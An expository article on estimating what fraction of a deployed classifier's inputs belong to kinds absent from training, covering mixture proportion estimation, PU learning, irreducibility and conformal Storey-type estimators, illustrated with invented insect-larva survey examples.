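# Estimating what fraction of deployment inputs lie outside anything seen in training

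## What does it mean for an input to lie outside training, and what is being estimated?

Some of the inputs a machine-learning system receives in deployment resemble its training data, and others belong to kinds that the training data never contained. Methods from two lines of research, novelty detection and PU learning, can estimate the fraction that belong to unfamiliar kinds, under some assumptions, without labelled deployment inputs. Novelty detection looks for inputs unlike a reference sample. PU learning (learning from positive and unlabelled data, a name that goes back to the early 2000s) trains classifiers when only one class has labels.

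*PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that recognises insects in freshwater samples so that scientists can detect environmental changes. The samples typically include species absent from its training data. The classifier assigns those specimens to species it was trained on, and the scientists draw wrong conclusions. The example is based on real work. *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* (Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues, 2010) presents BugID, a system that photographs larvae under a microscope and was trained on nine groups of stoneflies common in the Pacific Northwest. BugID named 94.5% of images correctly when every specimen belonged to one of the nine groups. But its classifier can output only those nine names, so it labels a mayfly larva as a stonefly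 unless a separate check rejects the larva first.

Most insect species are missing from training data. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that over 80% of insect species have not been scientifically described. Of the roughly two million described species of all kinds, only 65% have a record in GBIF, a database that pools sightings from many platforms. Developers also often train on a regional checklist, which deliberately leaves out well-documented species.

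The survey team wants to know the share of unfamiliar specimens because it limits how far they can trust the species counts. If a tenth of 1,000 larvae belong to species absent from the training set and none are filtered out, 100 larvae are counted as the wrong species, however accurate the classifier is on the rest. The team also wants each unfamiliar specimen flagged, so that a taxonomist can examine it and perhaps add its species to the training set. Taxonomists are scarce, and false alarms waste their limited time.

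### Two samples and a mixture

Estimation starts from two samples. The clean sample contains only inputs of known kinds: in the survey, photographs of larvae that experts have placed in one of the nine groups. The deployment sample contains whatever came out of the stream, without labels. Write K for the distribution of known inputs, N for the distribution of novel ones and D for the distribution that the system meets in use. Then

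D = (1 − π)K + πN

where π is the novel share. Each deployment input comes from N with probability π and from K otherwise, and nobody observes which. The two samples give information about K and D. There is no sample from N at all, so π and N both have to come out of the comparison.

The equation assumes that the known part of D is K itself, with the same species in the same proportions, photographed in the same way. BugID's image set had about 100 specimens of most of its species, and few streams will have that balance. Tuning an alarm on one deployment sample also requires N to stay the same afterwards. Liu and colleagues consider a fixed N appropriate for the insect survey but not where an adversary chooses the inputs.

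This is PU learning with the known inputs as the positive class. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, distinguish a single, partly labelled dataset from two independently drawn samples, one all positive and one unlabelled. Training data and a sample of deployment inputs fit the second description, which they call the case-control scenario. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, divide the problem into two tasks. Mixture proportion estimation estimates the share of known inputs in the unlabelled data, and PU learning in the narrow sense uses that share to train a classifier that separates known inputs from novel ones. Their motivating question is what to do when a deployed classifier receives inputs from a class that was absent from its training data.

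Terms and symbols differ across these papers in ways that can mislead a reader comparing them. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, use the same equation and the same π, but treat the known inputs as negative because their detector looks for novelties. The symbol α stands for the novel share (π) in Liu and colleagues, but for the known share (1 − π) in Garg and colleagues.

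The older approach to novelty detection used only the clean sample and declared an input novel if it fell where known inputs are rare. In *Novelty detection*, Scott and Blanchard (2009) argued that adding an unlabelled sample gives detectors that become optimal as data accumulate, whatever the novel inputs look like. The benefit is clearest when novel inputs fall where known inputs are common. One such input looks ordinary, but many of them make the deployment sample denser in that region than it would be under K alone, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, and that excess can be measured.

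### Three quantities that "outside training" can mean

Suppose the survey recorded only each larva's body shape, and there were four shapes. The numbers below are invented. With large enough samples, the survey team can learn the first two columns of counts, but not the last one.

| Body shape | Expected in 1,000 known larvae | Found in 1,000 deployment larvae | Truly novel among those found |
|---|---|---|---|
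| Slender | 400 | 340 | 20 |
| Flat | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Stout | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Curled | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |

In the narrowest sense, an input is outside training if it falls where K puts no probability. The outside-support share is the fraction of deployment inputs that do. No known larva is curled, so this share is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

On a second reading, the quantity to estimate is the smallest novel share consistent with K and D, written π_min. It is found by counting as many deployment larvae as possible as known. Known larvae are slender, flat and stout in the proportions 4 : 4 : 2, so the 340 slender larvae in deployment allow at most 850 known larvae (340 slender, 340 flat and 170 stout). The remaining 20 flat, 30 stout and 100 curled larvae must be novel, so π_min is 15%. Patra and Sen (2012) give the general definition in *Estimation of a Two-component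 Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing*. In the notation above, π_min is the smallest γ for which [D − (1 − γ)K]/γ is a probability distribution.

The true novel share π is 20%. The difference between π and π_min comes from 50 novel larvae, of which 20 are slender, 20 flat and 10 stout. This is exactly the mix expected among 50 known larvae, so no amount of data on body shape would reveal that they are novel.

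The outside-support share is never more than π_min, and π_min is never more than π. π_min equals π if N is irreducible, meaning that N is not itself a mixture containing some of K.

The outside-support share can be zero even when π_min equals π. Patra and Sen note that π_min equals π whenever the novel inputs occupy only part of the range that known inputs occupy. If a third of the larvae were novel and all of those were flat, π_min would be exactly a third, but a team that searched only for body shapes it had never seen would find nothing. Real insects come close to this case. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *CUBE* that unknown species may share wing shapes, textures and colours with known ones. In the worst case, N looks the same as K, and π_min is zero whatever π is.

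The two smaller quantities also depend on what the camera records. BugID photographs larvae from above, and Lytle and colleagues say this view misses many of the characters taxonomists normally use. A second camera angle could raise the outside-support share or π_min with no change in the stream. The true share π depends on what someone decides to count as a separate kind, not on the camera. Chen and colleagues collected 197 moth images on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, covering 133 species outside their training set. They judge 59 of those species likely to be new to science because their DNA differs by more than 1.5% from the closest database match. That cut-off is commonly used to tell sibling species apart, and a different one could change the count.

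### Flagging inputs and estimating a share

The system gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher the less the input looks like the known ones, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. BugID does this with a probability model of images from its nine groups, and rejects an image that is too unlikely under the model to belong to any of them. Recall is the fraction of novel inputs that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the fraction of known inputs that do. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged.

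The share of inputs that a detector flags can differ from the share that are novel, so a detector that flags 6% of inputs doesn't show that 6% are novel. Here are two invented streams, with 10,000 larvae from each run through the same detector at the same threshold.

| | Stream A | Stream B |
|---|---|---|
| Novel larvae | 200 | 1,000 |
| Novel larvae that raise an alarm | 110 (recall 55%) | 150 (recall 15%) |
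| Known larvae | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Known larvae that raise an alarm | 490 (false alarm rate 5%) | 450 (false alarm rate 5%) |
| All alarms | 600 (6%) | 600 (6%) |

The detector flags 6% of larvae in each stream, although novel larvae make up 2% of stream A and 10% of stream B. It would still flag about 5% of larvae in a third stream with no novel ones.

The arithmetic behind the table is

share flagged = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × recall.

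The deployment sample gives the left-hand side and the clean sample gives the false alarm rate. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, π and recall, and measuring recall directly would take labelled novel inputs, which nobody has. But recall cannot exceed 100%, so at least (6 − 5)/(100 − 5), or about 1.1%, of the larvae in each stream must be novel. The true fraction in stream B is much higher.

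Recall measured on one set of novel inputs also may not hold for another. For each of three regions, Chen and colleagues built three sets of unseen species: local moths, Australian moths, and arthropods other than moths. When they compared the best detectors on each set, the local moths were substantially harder to detect than the other two groups, probably because they are more closely related to the training species. A detector with high recall on Australian moths could therefore behave as in stream B when the unseen species are local.

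Published error rates show how far the flagged share can differ from the true one. Lytle and colleagues tested BugID on ten groups absent from its training: six mayflies, two caddisflies, another stonefly and an amphipod. At the strictest of the three settings they report, it rejected 89.8% of those images, along with 38.9% of the images of stoneflies it had been trained on. If 5% of a stream's larvae were novel, BugID would flag about 41% of all the larvae at those rates. Newer detectors do better, though on different insects and photographs. On the Panama images, Tan and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 16.1% at 95% recall, the lowest in a comparison with ten earlier methods. If 2% of inputs were novel, that detector would flag nearly 18% of inputs, and about nine in ten alarms would be false.

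A survey team could also estimate the share of novel larvae quite well when flagging individual larvae would be little better than guessing. In the body-shape example, the counts show that at least 20 of the 360 flat larvae are novel, but nothing in the record shows which ones.

### What the clean sample stands for when nobody can list the training set

"Known" has an obvious meaning with nine groups of stoneflies, but it is harder to define for large models. Chen and colleagues also tested a classifier built on BioCLIP, a foundation model for species recognition with a very large training set of its own. To keep the test fair, they first had to remove every species BioCLIP had already seen, which was possible because they could check which species those were. They also note that some detection methods need the training or validation data at set-up, which end users may not have.

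For models trained on images and text from across the internet, it is impossible in practice to list every kind seen in training. Whether an input lies outside training is still a question at this scale. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery with frontier models, describes vision-language models as biased towards a closed set of answers despite their internet-scale training, because they are given a limited list of candidate labels.

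In such cases, somebody has to assemble a reference set to serve as the clean sample. The definitions don't require the clean sample to be the training set. Liu and colleagues describe it as curated data containing only the known categories of interest, and Blanchard and colleagues suggest that it might come from an expert or a controlled experiment. But π then measures the share of deployment inputs outside the reference set, rather than outside training. If the reference set omits kinds of input that the model saw in training, π overstates the share outside training. If it includes kinds that the model never saw, π understates it.

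Even a reference set that contains the right kinds can misrepresent them. Most PU methods assume that every known input had the same chance of entering the labelled sample, which Bekker and Davis call selection completely at random. A curator who keeps only intact, well-lit specimens breaks that assumption, and broken or discoloured larvae of familiar species may then count towards the novel share. Lytle and colleagues kept damaged specimens in their image set, along with photographs in which legs or antennae were out of frame.

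## When do unlabelled deployment inputs determine the novel share?

Suppose the clean sample is sound and both samples are so large that the survey team knows K and D exactly. The team still can't work out π without assuming something about N. Start from the true mixture, choose any amount δ between 0 and 1 − π, and move that much of K into the novel component:

D = (1 − π − δ)K + (π + δ)N′, where N′ = (πN + δK)/(π + δ).

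N′ is a valid probability distribution, and the right-hand side still equals D. Streams with novel shares π and π + δ can therefore produce the same photographs in the same proportions, so π is not identifiable. If δ = 1 − π, the known component vanishes and N′ is D itself. Blanchard and colleagues point out that even this case, where every deployment input is novel, fits the data.

Jain, White and colleagues (2016) prove in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* that the known shares consistent with K and D form an interval from zero up to some maximum. Every share in that interval explains the data equally well, so the likelihood should be flat across it and fall beyond the maximum. A team with just the two samples can hope to find only that maximum.

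### The largest known share

Take any set S of inputs. Known inputs by themselves contribute (1 − π)K(S) to D(S), so D(S) is at least that large. Every set with K(S) > 0 therefore caps the known share at D(S)/K(S), and the tightest cap is

κ(D|K) = inf D(S)/K(S), over all sets S with K(S) > 0.

The infimum is the greatest lower bound of the ratios, and it is their minimum if some set attains it. If the inputs have densities, κ(D|K) is in effect the lowest value of d(x)/k(x) among inputs where k(x) is positive.

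The two streams with 6% alarms and a 5% false alarm rate provide one such cap. If S is the set of inputs that raise no alarm, D(S)/K(S) is 94/95. The known share is therefore at most 98.9%, so π is at least about 1.1%, as found earlier. Other sets may give tighter caps.

The known share can equal the tightest cap, κ(D|K). Subtracting κ(D|K) times K from D leaves no set with negative probability, so the remainder, once rescaled, could be the novel distribution. The maximum known share is therefore κ(D|K), and the minimum novel share is π_min = 1 − κ(D|K).

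To see how far π_min falls short of π, divide the mixture equation by K(S):

D(S)/K(S) = (1 − π) + π · N(S)/K(S).

Taking the infimum of both sides gives κ(D|K) = (1 − π) + πκ(N|K), and therefore

π_min = π(1 − κ(N|K)).

Here κ(N|K) is the largest share of N that could come from K. If it is 0.4, the estimate converges to 60% of the true novel share.

### A river and a lake

Suppose there are three kinds of photograph, called cells A, B and C. The known larvae divide equally between A and B. At both sites 10% of larvae are novel, but none of the novel larvae in the river fall in cell B.

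| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known larvae, K | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Novel larvae in the river | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| All larvae in the river | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Novel larvae in the lake | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All larvae in the lake | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

For the river, D/K is 0.94 in cell A and 0.90 in cell B. The known share can be at most 0.90, so the estimate of π is 0.10, which is correct. The outside-support share is only 0.08 because a fifth of the novel larvae are in cell A. The estimate of π also counts these larvae. Cell B has no novel larvae, so we can use it to calculate how many known larvae to expect in cell A, and cell A has more larvae than that.

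For the lake, D/K is 0.94 in both cells, so the estimate is 0.06, the same as the outside-support share. More photographs would only narrow the uncertainty around 0.06. The lake's novel distribution is 40% K and 60% larvae in cell C, so κ(N|K) is 0.4 and π_min is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

The river team can't tell that it has the better case, because its data also fit a novel share of 30%, with novel larvae spread over the cells as (0.40, 0.33, 0.27). Its answer of 10% is right, but that depends on a fact about the novel larvae that the team never observes.

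### Three assumptions about the novel inputs

The strongest assumption in common use is that the supports are disjoint, meaning that novel inputs never fall where known inputs do. This assumption fails for both the river and the lake. Where it holds, the share of inputs outside the known support equals π, so a team only has to count those inputs.

A less demanding condition is the existence of an anchor set, a region where known inputs sometimes fall and novel inputs never do, such as cell B in the river. On an anchor set, D/K is exactly 1 − π, however much the two distributions overlap elsewhere. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) adds a margin γ by requiring the region to hold at least a fraction γ of the known inputs.

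Irreducibility is weaker still. It requires κ(N|K) = 0, so N(S)/K(S) can get arbitrarily close to zero, even if no set S brings it to zero. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that an anchor set makes zero the minimum of the ratio, while irreducibility makes it only the infimum. By the formula above, when π is positive, π_min = π if and only if irreducibility holds.

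Unlabelled deployment inputs determine the novel share only if known inputs have a region of their own, or something arbitrarily close to one. Whether novel inputs have such a region doesn't matter. In the lake, 60% of them do, and the estimate is still wrong.

Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, restate the condition in terms of the probability that a single input is known, given how it looks. The highest such probability is (1 − π)/κ(D|K), and irreducibility holds when this is 100%. In the lake it is 0.90/0.94, or 95.7%, so even the most familiar-looking photograph has about a 4% chance of showing a novel larva.

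Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, consider the condition reasonable for many classification problems. Their example is handwriting, where every digit has some instances written so clearly that nobody could mistake them for another digit. The insect survey may also meet the condition. If one of BugID's nine groups made up a tenth of the known larvae and nothing novel resembled it, that group would be an anchor set with margin 0.1, provided the known groups kept their proportions in deployment.

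Zhu and colleagues describe applications where the condition probably fails. In one, a gamma-ray detector looks for caesium-137, whose energy spectrum a laboratory can measure, against background radiation that varies from place to place. The background typically covers a wider range of energies than the caesium does, so every energy caesium emits also appears in the background. In a marketing example, the known class is people who buy a product, and no demographic profile makes a purchase certain. In both cases, the unobserved component covers the observed one's whole range. A service that accepts any image from anyone is probably closer to the gamma-ray case than to the insect survey.

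Spread matters in the same way for normal distributions. According to Sanderson and Scott, irreducibility holds for two normal distributions with different means if the variance of the known one is no smaller than that of the novel one. Suppose instead that known scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while novel scores have standard deviation 2. With a true novel share of 10%, π_min is 5.8% if the novel mean is 1, 8.9% if it is 3 and 9.9% if it is 5. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) observe in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that κ falls to zero very fast as the means move apart. A violation of irreducibility can therefore be harmless, depending on how much of N overlaps the most typical known inputs.

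A deployer can't tell from the two samples whether irreducibility holds. Yao and colleagues note that checking it would require a sample from N, which nobody has. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) describes the anchor-set assumption of Garg and colleagues as a condition invoked after the fact. Their algorithm doesn't impose the assumption, and it returns a number without warning whether or not the assumption holds.

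### Why irreducibility guarantees no speed

Irreducibility is enough to determine the novel share when data is unlimited, but a team with finite data has to estimate D(S)/K(S) in regions where novel inputs are rare compared with known ones. Those regions may contain very few inputs of any kind.

Suppose the anomaly scores of known inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and those of novel inputs with mean 1, both with standard deviation 1, and the novel share π is 10%. The ratio of novel to known inputs shrinks as the score falls but never reaches zero. The table gives the estimate of π from inputs that score below each of four cut-offs. The standard errors assume 10,000 inputs in each sample.

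| Scores below | Known inputs in the region | Estimate with unlimited data | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 6.8% | 1.4 points |
| −1 | 1,587 | 8.6% | 3.1 points |
| −2 | 228 | 9.4% | 8.6 points |
| −3 | 13 | 9.8% | 36 points |

Lowering the cut-off reduces bias but adds noise, and no cut-off gives exactly 10%. The team can use lower cut-offs as its samples grow, so the estimate converges, but more slowly than an ordinary average would.

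The problem can be worse than it is with normal curves. Suppose π is 90% and N is the same as K except that it leaves out one region, where one known input in a billion falls. N is irreducible, so unlimited data would reveal π. But two samples of a million inputs each would almost certainly contain nothing from that region, and they would look like two samples from K. A sensible estimator would return a figure near zero, about 90 points too low. Larger samples don't always solve this, because for any sample size there is another N whose missing region is too small to detect.

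Blanchard and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the input space is infinite, then for any estimator and any pair of sample sizes, there are distributions on which the average error exceeds a fixed constant that doesn't depend on the sample sizes. For the same reason, a useful upper confidence limit on π requires further assumptions.

An anchor set removes the problem because its size stays fixed as the samples grow. A region holding a fraction γ of known inputs contains about γn of a clean sample of n, and the counting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(γn). In the river, with 10,000 larvae in each sample, cell B alone would give an estimate of π with a standard error of about 1.3 points.

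The team also has to find the region, which takes slightly more data. Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, established the first rate of convergence under an added assumption about the distributions. Yao and colleagues identify that assumption as the existence of an anchor set and give the rate as √(log n/n), where n is the size of the smaller sample. The search has to cover a collection of candidate regions that is simple enough to estimate reliably but still includes one without novel inputs. In ordinary numerical space, the collection of all balls meets both requirements.

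Ramaswamy and colleagues replace the region with a smooth function that is close to its minimum on novel inputs and clearly higher on known ones. When the novel inputs sit exactly at the minimum, their estimators converge at the rate 1/√n. When they are only close to it, the guarantee allows for an error that no amount of data removes. In both cases, the constant in front of the rate depends on a margin that the deployer doesn't know, so a team can't use the theory to calculate how many photographs to take.

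### Knowing something about one region

If irreducibility fails, recovering π takes information from outside the two samples. Zhu and colleagues show that information about a single region can be enough. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a deployment input x is known is

P(known | x) = (1 − π)k(x)/d(x).

Choose any region R where known inputs occur, and let s be the highest value of this probability in R. The lowest value of d(x)/k(x) in R is then (1 − π)/s, so

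1 − π = s × (lowest value of d(x)/k(x) in R).

Irreducibility is the special case where R covers all known inputs and s is 1. In the lake example, let R be cell A. Then s is 0.45/0.47, or 95.7%, and multiplying it by 0.94 gives a known share of 0.90. The estimate of π rises from 6% to the correct 10%.

Their algorithm uses the theorem to repair existing estimators instead of replacing them. The steps below use the lake as an example.

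1. Choose an acceptance probability for each deployment input. It must be at least the probability that the input is known, and equal to it somewhere in R. The lake team keeps each photograph in cell A with probability 95.7%, and keeps everything in cells B and C.
2. Discard inputs at random accordingly, and record the fraction kept. Here it is 98%.
3. Run any estimator designed for irreducible problems on the clean sample and the thinned deployment sample. It returns a known share of about 0.918.
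4. Multiply that by the fraction kept, which gives 0.90.

Most of the discarded photographs show known larvae, which doesn't matter. Thinning reduces the total in cell A to the amount the known larvae alone account for, so cell A can now serve as an anchor set.

The acceptance probability need not be exact. If it is too high, the estimate of π lies between π_min and the truth. For example, with 97% in cell A, the lake estimate is 8.8%. Setting it too low is dangerous. At 90% the estimate is 15.4%, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake.

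One way for a deployer to learn s, suggested by Zhu and colleagues, is to use an annotator who is expert on only some of the inputs. If a taxonomist labelled 200 random lake photographs from cell A, the estimate of π would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, ignoring error in the counts. Labelling 200 photographs from the whole lake would give a standard error of about 2.1 points, but wouldn't require a clean sample or any assumption about K. So the method helps most when experts can judge only one region, or when labels there are much cheaper.

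Other knowledge can take the place of deployment labels. In the gamma-ray case, existing techniques give a lower bound on the background at certain energies. Alternatively, a labelled sample can come from a different population, provided that every type of input is at least as likely to be known there as in deployment, and equally likely for at least one type. A survey team might have such labels from a cleaner river, but would find it hard to confirm that this condition holds for the new river.

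Zhu and colleagues tested the algorithm with four existing estimators on ten set-ups, all of which violated irreducibility. The algorithm had a smaller average error than both the original estimator and the regrouping method described below in 37 of the 40 comparisons. On simulated gamma-ray data, it reduced the error of the DEDPUL estimator from 4.5 points to 1.3. The researchers took the side information from physics or from labelled data, so the experiments measure the benefit to someone who already has that information.

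### Regrouping

The earlier method from Yao and colleagues chooses a region R and counts the novel inputs in it as known. None of the remaining novel inputs fall in R, so R is an anchor set and a standard estimator converges to π(1 − N(R)). This is still too low, but it improves the estimate whenever N(R) is smaller than κ(N|K). In the lake, taking cell A as R gives 8% instead of 6%.

To do this exactly, a deployer would need to know which inputs in R are novel. The practical version instead copies into the known sample the 10% of deployment inputs that look most like known ones. This needs no extra knowledge, but the guarantee no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues prove that an idealised form of the practical version lowers the estimated known share even when irreducibility holds and the original estimate was correct. In the river, with samples of equal size, copying a tenth of the deployment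 larvae, all from cell B, raises the estimated novel share from 10% to 17.5%.

That upward push can offset the usual underestimate when irreducibility fails, which may explain the improvements that Yao and colleagues observed, but it can also overshoot. Regrouping increased the original estimator's error in 22 of the 40 comparisons above.

The river's data are the same whether 10% or 30% of its larvae are novel, so no method that uses only those data can distinguish the two cases.

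### Independence between features

Two papers from 2026 replace irreducibility with an assumption about how features vary together. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) assume that two features are independent within a class, and they allow both samples to be mixtures. When one sample is clean, as here, the useful assumption is that the features are independent within the novel class, which nobody has observed separately.

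In an invented example, a survey records whether each larva has a dark head and whether its gills are visible. Among known larvae, 40% have both features, 10% have only a dark head, 10% have only visible gills and 40% have neither. In deployment the figures are 37%, 13%, 13% and 37%. The lowest ratio of deployment to known frequency is 37/40, so π_min is 7.5%. For any larger candidate share, the team can subtract the known larvae's contribution from the deployment figures and examine what remains.

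| Candidate novel share | Both features | Dark head only | Visible gills only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 34% | 16% | 16% | 34% |

The two features are independent in the remainder only when the candidate share is 20%. If the team can justify assuming independence among novel larvae, then π is 20%, well above the value under the irreducible reading. Hirose and colleagues estimate the share in essentially this way, by solving for the candidate share at which the association disappears. The equation can have two solutions, and they suggest using other functions of the features to choose between them.

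The independence assumption is hard to defend when "novel" covers many kinds. Half the novel larvae might be mayflies, most with dark heads and visible gills, and the other half caddisflies, most with neither. The two features could be independent within each group and still be strongly associated in the combined novel class. Hirose and colleagues also treat a weaker condition, in which the features are independent once other features are held fixed. This might help if those other features separated the groups.

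Unlike irreducibility, independence can be at least partly tested. Hirose and colleagues provide tests that work on unlabelled mixtures, including one for use after the share has been estimated. Such a test could not check anything in the larva example, because two yes-or-no features give only one equation, and estimating the share already requires it. Features with more possible values give more equations, so a bad fit is then evidence against independence.

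Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, use several unlabelled mixtures of the same components and need no clean sample. Each component must have at least one pair of independent features, and the pair can differ between components. This suits a novel class made up of several kinds better, since each kind can be its own component. But the method needs at least as many mixtures as components. The mixtures' proportions must also differ enough, and the components must meet further conditions. If the novel larvae belonged to ten groups and the known larvae counted as one component, a team would need at least eleven mixtures. An organisation monitoring dozens of streams might have that many, but it would have to assume that each group looks the same in every stream, and it wouldn't know beforehand that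 there were ten groups.

Kanamori and colleagues can construct a candidate component and then check for independence in held-out data. They say that there is generally no such direct check for irreducibility.

A model of the distributions is another possible source of information. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* obtains identification by restricting the form of the density ratio between the classes. A deployer might be able to justify such a form for a few well-understood measurements, but it is hard to see how they could do so for photographs or for a novel class with no known members.

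### What is lost when inputs become scores

Photographs have too many dimensions for a cell-by-cell comparison of K and D, so practical methods usually reduce each input to a single score. Doing so can lower π_min but cannot raise it.

Let g turn an input into a score, and let K_g and D_g be the distributions of scores under K and D. For any set T of scores, let S be the set of inputs whose scores fall in T. Then D_g(T) = D(S) and K_g(T) = K(S), so every ratio D_g(T)/K_g(T) is also a ratio D(S)/K(S). There may be further ratios from sets of inputs that can't be defined by score alone. An infimum over fewer sets can't be lower, so κ(D_g|K_g) ≥ κ(D|K), and the π_min computed from scores can't exceed the π_min computed from inputs. Blanchard and colleagues prove a parallel result for classifiers. A restricted collection of them gives a lower bound on the novel share, and the collection of all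 classifiers attains it.

In the river example, π_min is 10% when all three cells are kept separate. A score that only separates cell C from the other two reduces the estimate to 8%, even though every input it flags is novel. A score that isolates cell B keeps the full 10% while grouping the obviously novel larvae of cell C with the mostly known larvae of cell A. For estimating the share, picking out the inputs most certain to be known is more useful than picking out those most certain to be novel.

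An anomaly score can discard all the information about the novel share. In the earlier example, a third of the larvae were novel, all the novel ones were flat, and counting body shapes gave the correct share. If an anomaly score assigned the same value to every familiar shape, its distribution would be the same in K and D, and π_min would be zero.

Reducing each input to a score leaves κ unchanged if the score is d(x)/k(x) or any strictly increasing function of it, because the inputs with the lowest ratios stay together at one end of the scale. A classifier trained to separate the known sample from the deployment sample approximates such a score, and Jain and colleagues use classifiers of this kind to reduce many dimensions to one. An anomaly score built from the clean sample alone uses no information about D, so it may not keep those inputs apart from the rest.

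## How is the share estimated without training a new classifier?

A survey team that already has an anomaly detector can estimate the novel share from the detector's scores. Reducing each photograph to a score may lower π_min, as explained above, but the estimate then takes little computation. The team needs scores for the deployment larvae and for some known larvae that weren't used to build the detector.

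### Conformal p-values

An anomaly score of 7.3 means little until we know how often known larvae score that high. A conformal p-value turns the score into a rank among n held-out known inputs:

p = (1 + number of held-out known inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 49 of 999 held-out larvae score at least as high as a deployment larva, the deployment larva's p-value is (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.05. If none do, its p-value is 0.001, the lowest possible value.

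If the deployment larva belongs to a known species, its score is one more draw from the distribution that produced the other 999, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Its p-value is therefore equally likely to be 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) gives this argument, which works for any score without ties. With a poor detector, known larvae still have uniform p-values, but novel larvae may have nearly uniform ones too.

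In a real batch, the p-values of known larvae are only nearly uniform, partly because every deployment larva is compared with the same held-out sample. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that if the held-out scores happen to be low, all the p-values tend to be too small. With 999 held-out larvae, the fraction of known deployment larvae with p-values above 0.5 would typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, and scoring more deployment larvae wouldn't reduce that error.

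The larvae used to train the detector can't also serve as the held-out sample. Detectors usually give their training examples lower scores, so new larvae of the same species would look unusual by comparison and inflate the estimate.

### Storey's estimator

Novel inputs tend to have high scores and therefore small p-values, so the large p-values should come mostly from known inputs. Storey's estimator, a method from multiple hypothesis testing, extrapolates from these large p-values to the share of all inputs that are known.

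Choose a cut-off λ between 0 and 1. A fraction 1 − λ of known inputs have p-values above λ. Among m deployment inputs, about (1 − π)m are known, so about (1 − π)m(1 − λ) known inputs lie above the cut-off. If no novel inputs lie there, that is the whole count C, and solving for the known share gives C/(m(1 − λ)). The usual version adds 1 to the count, for a reason that comes up below:

estimated known share = (1 + C) / (m(1 − λ)).

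Suppose a team scores 1,000 larvae, sets λ at 0.5 and finds 460 p-values above it. The estimated known share is (1 + 460)/500 = 0.922, so the estimated novel share is 7.8%. With 999 held-out larvae, the standard error is about 4.3 percentage points, so the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero.

Without the added 1, this is one of the caps D(S)/K(S) from the previous section. Here S is the more ordinary-looking half of the score range, which holds 50% of known larvae and 46% of deployment larvae.

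The estimator counts every novel input above the cut-off as known. If 100 of the 1,000 larvae were novel, about 450 of the p-values above 0.5 would come from the 900 known larvae, and the other 10 would come from novel larvae that the detector scored as ordinary. The estimator doubles the count to account for known larvae with p-values below 0.5, so those 10 novel larvae add 20 to the estimated number of known ones. As a share of the sample, that excess is the term π · N(S)/K(S) from the previous section.

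Raising λ usually leaves fewer novel inputs above it, but also fewer inputs overall to count. The earlier table for two normal curves shows the same trade-off. Its cut-offs at scores of 0 and −1 correspond to λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.84. Gao and Roquain (2026) say in *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* that researchers have never agreed on which λ to use, though 0.5 is a common default.

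A high cut-off λ makes sense if novel inputs become steadily rarer as p approaches 1. Some statisticians assume this, including Langaas and colleagues, whose work *Extending the Patra-Sen Approach to Estimating the Background Component* (2021) reviews. But a detector that measures texture in photographs might rate a smooth, pale larva of an unknown species as more ordinary than most stoneflies. The larva's p-value would then be close to 1, and raising λ would only give such larvae more weight.

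### Letting the data choose the cut-off

Gao and Roquain's min-Storey estimator, published in March 2026, computes Storey's estimate at every cut-off up to a maximum and keeps the smallest. Novel inputs can only push Storey's estimate up, so the smallest value should be the least inflated. It may also be small by chance, so Gao and Roquain multiply it by a correction factor slightly above 1, which they compute by simulation.

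The interval-min-Storey estimator allows an upper limit on the p-values it counts, as well as a lower one. It counts the p-values between λ and μ and divides by m(μ − λ). It then searches for the interval with the lowest result and applies its own correction. This helps when many novel inputs have p-values near 1, because the interval can exclude them. However, it relies on known inputs having uniform p-values, whereas the min-Storey estimator also tolerates known inputs whose p-values are too large.

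Gao and Roquain illustrate the difference with a simulation of 1,000 held-out known inputs and 1,000 deployment inputs, half of them novel. They gave the novel inputs two kinds of score, so that some of their p-values cluster in the middle of the range and others near 1. The table shows averages over 400 runs.

| Estimator | Estimated known share | Implied novel share |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 | 50% |
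| Interval-min-Storey | 0.71 | 29% |
| Min-Storey | 0.79 | 21% |
| Storey, best of three fixed cut-offs | 0.82 | 18% |
| Storey, second of the three | 0.85 | 15% |
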